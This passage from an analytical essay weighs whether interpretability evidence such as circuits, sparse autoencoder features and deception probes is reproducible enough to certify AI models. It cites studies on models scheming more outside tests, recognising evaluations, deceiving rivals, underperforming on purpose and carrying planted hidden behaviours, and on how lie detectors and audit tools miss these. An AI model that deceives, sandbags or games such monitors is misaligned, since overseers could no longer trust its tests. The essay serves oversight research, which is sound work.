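where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions and $P_D$ how often it occurs under conditions like those of ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim allows up to 10% in use. If $ED$ is −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, and the model fails a limit that it seemed to meet comfortably.

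When a model recognises that it is being tested, some claims become less reliable than others. A test that shows the model can do something remains valid. An upper limit on a behaviour also holds if the test provokes that behaviour at least as strongly as ordinary use does. Estimates of how often something happens become less certain, and limits on behaviour that the model can suppress, such as deception, may be badly wrong. In the opening case, a confirmed ability to write attack code is safe to report, but a 95% refusal rate needs a check that the model refuses as often outside tests.

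Auditors can make that check without white-box access by giving the model the same tasks in a test-like and a realistic setting. But if the model also recognises the realistic setting as a test, the two rates will match and the auditor will wrongly conclude that recognition makes no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

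### Results that would count against this view

The strongest evidence against this case would be a series of models that passed realistic behavioural tests, caused harm in use, and had shown warning signs in interpretability analysis before the harm. Analysis done afterwards would be weaker evidence, because an analyst who already knows about the harm can probably find a feature that seems to explain it.

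Controlled trials could provide evidence sooner. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if internal methods proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. If internal methods proved better, that would count against relying on behaviour alone. So far, the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues favours behavioural tests, though a fairer trial would include clean models and a more capable investigator.

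Several accredited auditors could test the argument that behavioural results are comparable across vendors by assessing the same model against the same behavioural claim, each choosing their own prompts and scoring. If some passed the model and others failed it, buyers would have no more reason to trust behavioural results than internal ones when comparing vendors.

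## The case that interpretability findings are too unstable to certify on

Mahale applied a similar test to interpretability evidence. Two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool should make compatible claims about it, even if they choose different settings. Circuits failed badly. If the result holds generally, a certifier who accepts one analyst's circuit could as easily have received a contradictory one from an equally qualified analyst.

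### A statement for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, and its fourth annex lists what the documentation must contain. On the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, point 2(b) covers the system's design, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Point 2(e) covers human oversight and the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. Point 3, on monitoring and control, mentions those measures again. The short statements that Mahale derived from circuits follow these points.

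Mahale regards interpretability as the obvious source for such statements, but Annex IV mentions neither circuits nor activations. A provider could describe a system's general logic by explaining its architecture, what the developers trained it to do and how its filters work. Point 2(g) also requires test logs and signed, dated test reports, the kind of process records ISO/IEC 42001 auditors already collect.

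The documentation duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. For AI in products covered by certain EU product laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

Mahale's result applies to ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and STAR for AI only by inference, since none of these schemes requires Annex IV documentation or requires an auditor to decide whether a circuit is correct. The inference is reasonable for a certificate that makes a model-property claim, because ISO wants independent auditors to reach similar conclusions and US accountants need criteria that permit reasonably consistent measurement. It does not apply to a certificate that only confirms that the provider carried out a circuit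 analysis, because two analysts can both carry out the analysis and disagree about the result.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale simulated the study's human analysts by repeating the search for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small under every combination of seven choices, using published settings that an analyst could defend. Mahale also publicly committed to the analysis plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

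The seven choices are:

- the score by which the search ranks the model's connections (seven options)
- the method for switching off the parts outside the circuit (seven)
- the type of corrupted prompt (four)
- the metric for judging how well the circuit performs (four)
- the threshold that determines how large the circuit becomes (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

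Two of the switching-off methods don't use a corrupted prompt, so the second and third choices have $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations instead of 28. The full plan therefore had $7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$ analyses. Every analysis that used one of the seven scores crashed because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold rule in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a statement.

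Mahale used a fixed program to write the statements because a language model might have described the same circuit differently between runs. Each statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed (spread over many components), which allowed nine different statements.

### Flip rate, modal share and filability

Suppose $N$ analyses produce statements, and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$. Mahale defines the flip rate as

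$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

which is the chance that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. The modal share is the proportion that lead to the most common statement:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

Suppose ten analysts examine a model. Six report that a behaviour arises in the early layers, three in the late layers and one in the middle layers. The modal share is 6/10, or 0.6. The ten analysts form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on the early layers and three on the late layers. The remaining 27 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 27/45, which is also 0.6, but only by coincidence. If all four dissenters had chosen the late layers, the modal share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would fall to 24/45, or about 0.53.

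Mahale calls a statement filable at a tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

and set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance. The ten analysts fail at all three, because even the loosest requires eight of them to agree. A split of eight, one and one would pass at 20%, although 17 of the 45 pairs (38%) would still disagree. Agreement is also a separate matter from whether the majority is right.

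To apply the rule, a provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider then reports the modal share, the flip rate and how many analyses failed under each setting. Auditors who are not interpretability researchers can use the rule because the certifier does not have to decide which setting is correct. However, because the provider writes the list, it could raise the modal share by leaving out settings with awkward results, and probably only a specialist would notice.

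In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%, and the modal share was 41.1%, about half of what the loosest tolerance requires. The flip rate could not have been much above 89%, which is the rate when nine statements are equally common. Mahale also tried coarser wording, finer wording, and statements meant for people affected by an automated decision. A statement with only two possible versions did best, with a modal share of 72.9%, but still failed.

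The circuits had little in common. Mahale measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4%, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 80%. Differences in size partly explain the low overlap. A third of the circuits had ten connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-connection circuit contained all ten connections of a smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.1%. About 18% of pairs combine these two sizes.

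### What standardising the method would achieve

A standards body could try to reduce the disagreement by requiring everyone to use the same setting for one choice. The following table shows how many pairs of analyses would still have led to different statements.

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
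| Method for switching off the rest of the model | 70.1% |
| Score for ranking connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Standardising any single choice would not come close to solving the problem, and it would be easy to standardise the wrong one. The switching-off method and the corrupted prompt together explain 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explains only 0.7%. Someone who compared only the circuits would therefore not standardise the metric, although it matters most for the statements the provider files.

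If a standard fixed all seven choices, every analyst would run the same analysis and the flip rate would fall to zero. But they would agree only because the standard fixed those choices, and a standard that fixed them differently might have led every analyst to the opposite statement.

Circuit size has a larger effect than any of the seven choices. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. It was 27.1% when the statement named only the layers, not the size. These are probably the fairest measures of disagreement about where the behaviour arises, and they are much lower than the headline 73.2%.

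Even so, they make the circuits look more consistent than they are. All the circuits with 5,000 connections produced the same statement, and so did all those with 10,000. The largest circuits include nearly a third of the model's connections, so a statement about them probably reveals little about the behaviour. Without these two sizes, about 45% of pairs of same-size circuits disagree.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

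One reason for the disagreement may be that a behaviour has no unique circuit. Suppose two components of a model each pass the name "Mary" to the output, and either is enough for the right answer. A circuit with either component alone would reproduce the behaviour and pass a test of whether it works on its own, and no number of extra prompts would show which of the two is "the" circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call this non-identifiability. They cite earlier work in which several incompatible explanations satisfied the field's own criteria equally well, and Mahale starts from the same premise. Méloux et al. distinguish non-identifiability from instability, in which changing the data or the method changes the circuit. One would expect instability if there is no unique circuit, but it can also come from small samples or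 rough approximations, which better methods could fix.

In their own experiments, Méloux and colleagues measured instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again with each one. The average overlap across models and tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 200 connections with that overlap would share about 144 of them. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would mean sharing about 178. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small, which suggests that the problem is not limited to old models.

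The most telling result comes from a task where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Méloux and colleagues searched for the circuit in seven ways on the same data. Six of the seven circuits performed about equally well, differing from the full model on 19% or 20% of the prompts, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 100% to less than 9%. An auditor who looked only at performance would have no reason to prefer one of the six over another.

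Part of the variation comes from estimating each connection's effect on the output instead of measuring it exactly. Exact measurement takes about two model runs per connection per prompt, or around 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small with 100 prompts. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to small changes. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, while the estimates often varied by more than their average. Mahale's searches used the same kind of estimate, so exact measurements might have given more consistent circuits.

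### Scores that depend on the test

Providers could also report a circuit's faithfulness, a score for how well it matches the model. The best-known Mary-and-John circuit scored 87%, meaning it kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got some scores above 100% and others below zero. They also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

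The circuit's score even depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another in the full model, and by 2 points on both in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives the circuit a score of $2/2.5 = 80\%$, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(50\% + 200\%)/2 = 125\%$. The 87% came from averaging first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores.

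Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines what the circuit has to explain. If the analyst sets the activations outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to include the parts that make the model say a name at all. If the analyst replaces them with their average over similar prompts, the averages still carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to explain the choice between the names. They confirmed the effect in tiny models that other researchers had built from known programs. Three search algorithms all recovered the correct circuit perfectly when "correct" was defined with the same ablation method as the search, but seemed to miss parts of it when the methods differed.

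Some analysts who seem to disagree may therefore be answering different questions. The statements in Mahale's study did not include the method each analysis used to switch off the rest of the model. A provider could easily add it, which would make the statements clearer but resolve only some of the disagreement, because 70.1% of Mahale's pairs still disagreed when both analyses used the same method.

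### Conflicting papers and the call for guidelines

Researchers have also reached conflicting conclusions in practice. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave competing explanations of how small neural networks learn group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. A third paper, in 2025, found that both were partly correct but that their methods were too different to compare directly. A certifier relying on peer review in 2024 could have cited either explanation.

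Lan and colleagues conclude that the field needs auditing guidelines and a way to keep them up to date. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines, and software would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following the claim would receive a warning.

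Their first examples of guidelines are general:

- Run the method on a randomised model and check that the finding disappears.
- Try several kinds of corrupted prompt and report how the result varies.
- Evaluate random or complete sets of data, and report the cases where the method fails.
- Follow up a probe with an intervention, such as activation patching.

An auditor could check all four without judging whether the finding is correct. Biologists have a comparable standard for the minimum information that researchers must report about certain genetic experiments.

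Lan and colleagues answer the possible objection that standards would restrict a young field by saying that guidelines should cover only the minimum and remain open to revision. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist or relying on them before anyone has tested them in practice. The platform was still a proposal when they wrote, and they had not yet recruited a community to run it.

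Guidelines would also make Mahale's rule more useful. If experts agreed that a metric was misleading, providers could legitimately drop it from the list of defensible settings. The modal share might then rise because of expert agreement rather than a provider's convenience.

### Whether Mahale's analysts were competent

Mahale assumes that published settings are defensible, but some of the circuits they produce hardly work. The smallest gave the right answer on only about 51% of prompts, which is about as well as guessing would do if "right" means preferring Mary to John. A third of the analyses ended with circuits of ten connections, so much of the disagreement may be between explanations that a careful analyst would have rejected.

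Some of the evidence from Méloux and colleagues has the same weakness. Their circuits for the Mary-and-John task in one Llama model had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so low overlap between them proves little. Their results on the task with years are stronger evidence because most of those circuits performed equally well.

The study also weights every combination of settings equally, whereas real analysts would probably choose popular settings more often and disagree less. The analyses that produced no circuit skew the mix further. Nearly every analysis produced a circuit under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour degrades when the analyst removes the circuit. Under sufficiency, which tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, 78% produced none. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts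 for 52% of the final statements instead of the planned 25%. A different mix could have raised or lowered the modal share.

Mahale reports that among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen connections. The searches therefore find something real about the model. But a certifier needs much more than an improvement on random choice, especially if it will use the certificate to tell customers where a behaviour comes from.

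### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different connections might still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Dutta, Gurevych and two co-authors (2026) studied how five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a sequence of words. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but their differences in structure did not correspond to differences in function. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in the same way, the analysts would agree on the mechanism and contradict each other only in how they described it.

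Mahale checked this by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but agreement can arise by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts and make unrelated mistakes would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

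This is a good answer for circuits that reproduce the behaviour. For the smallest circuits, a kappa near zero may only mean that two circuits gave independent random answers. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, including some that answered 95% of prompts correctly, although circuits that accurate make few mistakes to compare. Both studies can be correct, since Dutta and Gurevych changed the inputs while Mahale mainly changed the analyst's method.

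### Larger models and better methods

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and Mahale says nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models. Mahale plans to replicate it on Pythia-160m, a similarly sized model from a different family, using 924 searches and success criteria fixed in advance. Mahale promised to publish the result either way, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about commercial models.

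Other evidence on scale is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found less stability in the larger models they tested. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports more encouraging results for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, tracked over 300 billion tokens of training. That study tested whether conclusions carry over from one model to another, which matters for certification because a provider might want to show that an earlier analysis still applies to a new version. It did not test whether two analysts agree about the same model.

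Some of the instability seems fixable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a search method whose results change substantially less when new prompts are drawn from the same source. They also argue that large differences in faithfulness between individual prompts are mostly harmless, because extreme scores often come from how researchers define the measure.

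Changes in prompt wording are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model, so a better search method would not remove those differences. Because people can phrase a request in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one circuit that explains a whole task. Méloux and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording, with an average circuit overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing. Until researchers explain why these findings differ, a provider should at least state which wordings its circuit covers.

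*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if the dataset changes within stated limits. "Certified" in the title refers to this guarantee, not to certification by an auditor. The guarantee would help with disputes about which prompts the analyst used, but it does not cover a second analyst's choice of a different metric.

### Features and frozen probes

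Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two autoencoders trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common. The two differed only in their random starting points. If a provider's certificate depended on a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion", a second analyst who trained a new autoencoder might not find that feature.

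The figure depends on what counts as the same feature. Each feature has one direction in activation space for detecting it and another for writing it back. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict test in which two features match only if their two detecting directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and their two writing directions do too. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

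Two autoencoders can fail this test and still describe the same information. For instance, each might cover the same three-dimensional space with three features at right angles, but with one set rotated so that none of its features has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. The test would then count no shared features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many unstable features belonged to small groups that covered the same space each time, even though the individual features changed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. This weakens the argument from the 30% figure, because the features that matter most are also the most likely to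 reappear.

An auditor could therefore ask how stable the provider's cited feature is. The provider might train five autoencoders and report that the feature appeared in all of them. This could take a lot of compute for a large model, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests an indicator that requires only one training run. In the paper's tests, this statistic, called neighbour crowding, predicted stability better than five alternatives. However, a stable feature can still have the wrong label.

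The instability argument is weakest against a frozen probe, whose parameters the provider no longer changes, because everyone who reruns it on the stored prompts should get the same scores. Analysts can also check its alarms against the labels on the prompts, whereas a circuit analysis of a real language model has no such answer key. The statement "this probe caught 480 of these 500 attacks" would have a modal share of 1 or very close to it.

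The statement "the model's activations reliably reveal attacks" is much less well supported, because other analysts could reasonably choose different training prompts, layers and thresholds, and even the random starting point made a large difference to the Gemini probes. Nobody appears to have tested how probes vary with these choices as thoroughly as Mahale tested circuits. A certifier could start by giving ten teams the same model and labelled examples, letting each fit its own probe, and counting how many probes miss no more than 5% of the attacks in an unseen test set.

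## Whether a reproducible finding supports the claim it is cited for

Suppose all ten teams succeed, and each probe misses no more than 5% of the attacks in the test set. The certifier then knows that the result is reproducible. But if the attack prompts in both the training and test sets came from hacking forums, and the harmless ones from customer emails, all ten probes could have learned to recognise forum slang. They would then all miss an attack written in polite business English. An auditor would call this evidence reliable but barely relevant to the claim that the model's activations reveal attacks.

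### Probes that read something else

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found this problem in published lie detectors. They tested eight probes from earlier work on three sets of prompts in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. In another, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Every probe failed at least one test, and many seemed to track obedience to instructions or the likelihood of the answer instead of truth.

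Deception probes can also raise false alarms about harmless text. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that this often happened when a model was being sarcastic or only translating a deceptive line it had been given.

Better training data helps. Von Klinski's team took a set of elementary facts and added answers that conflict with instructions, and the resulting probe passed all three tests. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that could classify a model's hidden goal and its politically motivated falsehoods. They clearly failed only on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63. However, a score based on the models' self-reports did about as well as one of the main probes (a median of 0.913 against 0.908), so an auditor would have gained little from the probe in those tests.

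A certificate could also name the kind of deception the probe covers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each type after seeing the results.

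### What interpretability papers leave unstated

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. Economists routinely state theirs. For example, if people who took a training course earn more afterwards, that is evidence that the course raised their pay only if they didn't already differ from everyone else in some way that raises wages.

*Position*, the May 2026 paper by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu that criticised the Mary-and-John circuit, asks interpretability researchers to adopt the same habit. Authors would have to:

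- say in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence
- test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed

The paper codes ten well-known interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024 against these ideas. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some. None directly tested an assumption, but three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Three others did so with caveats, and only two distinguished the score from the assumptions. Both were written to expose weaknesses in such scores.

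The following table adapts three of Lin and Liu's examples.

| Method | Score that researchers report | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | How much the patch changes the behaviour | Whether the effect runs through other parts of the model that the patch switched on |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | How much the behaviour changes when the analyst strengthens the feature | Whether the feature is a basic unit of the model or one of several ways to divide up the same activations |
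| Probing, then removing what the probe reads | How much the behaviour changes after removal | Whether "no change" means the model ignores the information or keeps it elsewhere too |

The counts are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu hand-picked the ten papers, and a single person coded them. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but they used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption. The argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because a causal claim needs its assumptions even if every other paper omits them.

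An auditor without specialist knowledge could check that a provider's report lists assumptions and includes a test of at least one. Deciding whether the list is complete is much harder, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate.

### One assumption that reverses the conclusion

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example. A model receives a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and flip when reporting to a rival. An analyst fits a probe on conversations with allies to read the true bit from the model's activations, then applies the probe to conversations with rivals.

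| Speaker | True bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical. The training data therefore cannot show whether the probe reads the truth or the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In the rival rows the columns are opposites, so for any fixed set of scores

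$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer, so they are equally consistent with a probe that predicts that answer. An analyst who assumes that the probe detects truth would instead conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe on both kinds of conversation, it recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the information was still present. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

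A second result is closer to an auditor's situation. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt in their training data. A provider that tested only on honest ally conversations could have submitted either probe with a perfect score.

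The game is very simple, and because the prompt states the bit, the probes may only be detecting a retained copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the tested versions deceived reliably. The remedy still applies to the provider's attack probe. The test set needs harmless prompts full of hacking slang and attacks in polite English, so that style no longer predicts intent.

### Yoo's experiment with audit reports

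Even a well-supported finding can be cited for a claim it has nothing to do with. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, studied how internal evidence changes a written audit. The auditor was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, not a person, and it interpreted passages of AI law and policy instead of auditing a model. The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed a passage. This evidence included feature labels from a sparse autoencoder and the words Gemma's intermediate layers pointed towards.

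Yoo used 60 passages and ten evidence conditions, which gave 600 reports. The passage, the instructions and the auditor stayed the same while the evidence changed. Before seeing the reports, human reviewers wrote a brief on what each passage required. They then scored the 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence besides the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
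|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence hardly changed whether the reports were correct, but it lowered their grounding from 4.52 to 3.25. The auditor cited about as many pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence belonged to the right case (10.13) as when it belonged to the wrong one (9.65), so readers could not judge relevance by the number of citations. Of the 60 reports with another case's evidence, reviewers rated 39 as largely correct even though they misused that evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

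Some of these results follow from the design. An auditor given no internal evidence has little opportunity to misuse it. Every report with another case's evidence scored 5 for misuse, so the 39 are the ones that were also largely correct, and the auditor could get a report largely correct by reading the passage. Two reviewers who scored the same reports agreed much less about correctness (weighted kappa 0.25) than about misuse (0.88). The condition with both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, but it contained about seven times as many items as the extracts alone, so Yoo cannot say what caused the improvement.

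Gemma's activations are also a strange place to look for the meaning of a law, so the loss of grounding doesn't show that internal evidence would mislead an auditor about Gemma itself. The swap is the most useful part for certifiers, who could test their own auditors by giving them another model's internal findings. If an auditor still reaches the same conclusion about the model being audited, the original findings were not supporting it.

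### AuditBench and behaviours nobody planted

In AuditBench, a benchmark of planted behaviours by Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditing agent does have to find out something about the model it examines. Black-box tools did best overall, but two of the five internal tools helped on the easiest group of models. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other changed the target's activations to make it more likely to confess. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, despite their success with the bias against AI regulation.

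The internal tools gave an average gain of 6.7 percentage points on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. That gain almost disappeared for models that had the same training against confession but had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, the tools gave an average loss of 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations.

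Sheshadri and colleagues call the agent's failure to use good evidence the tool-to-agent gap. It also occurs with tools that don't rely on interpretability. One model became increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, and a black-box tool gave the agent summaries that described this behavior accurately, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A certifier would therefore have to test the examiner and the tool together.

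Results also depend on how a tool is built. Honesty steering, which pushes activations towards honest answers, lowered the agent's success in AuditBench. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) took the honesty direction from the model before anyone had planted a behaviour in it, and changed only the activations that looked dishonest. Their version doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours were revealed. A certificate that said only "examined with honesty steering" would not show which version was used.

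The models in a benchmark also need to show the behaviours they are labelled with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main results on larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more often than the unmodified Llama. Still, if a planted behaviour is too weak to appear, failing to find it may not be a flaw in the tool.

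The larger doubt is whether success with planted behaviours predicts success with natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, misleading parameter names caused Gemma-3-27B to misstate the range of values that a piece of code could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

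They then asked another AI model to predict whether edits like this would change a behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but didn't connect them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

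Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up as a topic that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, where it doesn't look odd. A high score on AuditBench may therefore partly measure how well a tool spots the traces of narrow fine-tuning, which is only correlated with the skill an auditor needs. The negative result covers only tools that read activations, not patching, and only behaviours that a simple edit can explain.

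### When several lines of evidence agree

Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe can be reproducible and still be misleading, and they call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three lines of evidence. To support a claim that a model reliably refuses a certain kind of request, the provider would supply a probe that recognises such requests, a patching result that identifies the components responsible for the refusal, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training. An outside examiner would reproduce all three.

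How much the agreement is worth depends on whether the lines can fail separately. Suppose each line supports the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. An auditor starts out thinking the claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the three lines make unrelated mistakes, their agreement gives odds of

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4^3 \approx 7.1,$$

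or a probability of about 88%. If all three depend on the same misleading prompts and so always pass or fail together, the second and third add nothing. The odds are then $4/9$, and the probability is only about 31%.

Seth and Sankarapu's three lines of evidence are probably only partly independent. The comparison starts from the probe or the circuit, so an error in either can carry over into it. A probe that tracks obedience might also pass the comparison, since safety training could change how a model follows instructions. The examiner would run the provider's published code, and with it the provider's choices, but controlling the test prompts would give some protection. A second team that wrote its own prompts and fitted its own probe would add more independence than a third analysis of the same data.

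The lines of evidence may also disagree without any of them being wrong. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception in a model and controlling it do not always succeed together. A probe might detect deception accurately even though changing the activations it reads has little effect on the model's behaviour. That would undermine a claim that those activations produce the deception, but it would not matter for an alarm, which only has to detect it. The provider and the examiner should therefore agree on the exact claim, and on which lines of evidence must support it, before they run the tests.

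### Training towards the measure

Once a certificate depends on a measure, providers have a reason to improve their scores on it. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a provider could train a model to produce clean probe results or a neat circuit that contributes little to its safety-relevant behavior in actual use. Even engineers acting in good faith may raise scores over time without making the models safer, if they always release the candidate model with the best probe score.

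Training can also make a probe unreliable without targeting it. Jayabahu cites work on four models in which probes' average AUROC outside their original domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used the probes. This is another reason to repeat the test on each new version.

Requiring three lines of evidence makes it harder for a provider to satisfy the measure when the claim is false, but this helps less if the provider can practise on all three. Test prompts that the provider has never seen would help more. If the examiner keeps these prompts and shares them with other examiners, they can still check the result, which they could not do if the provider used its own secret prompts.

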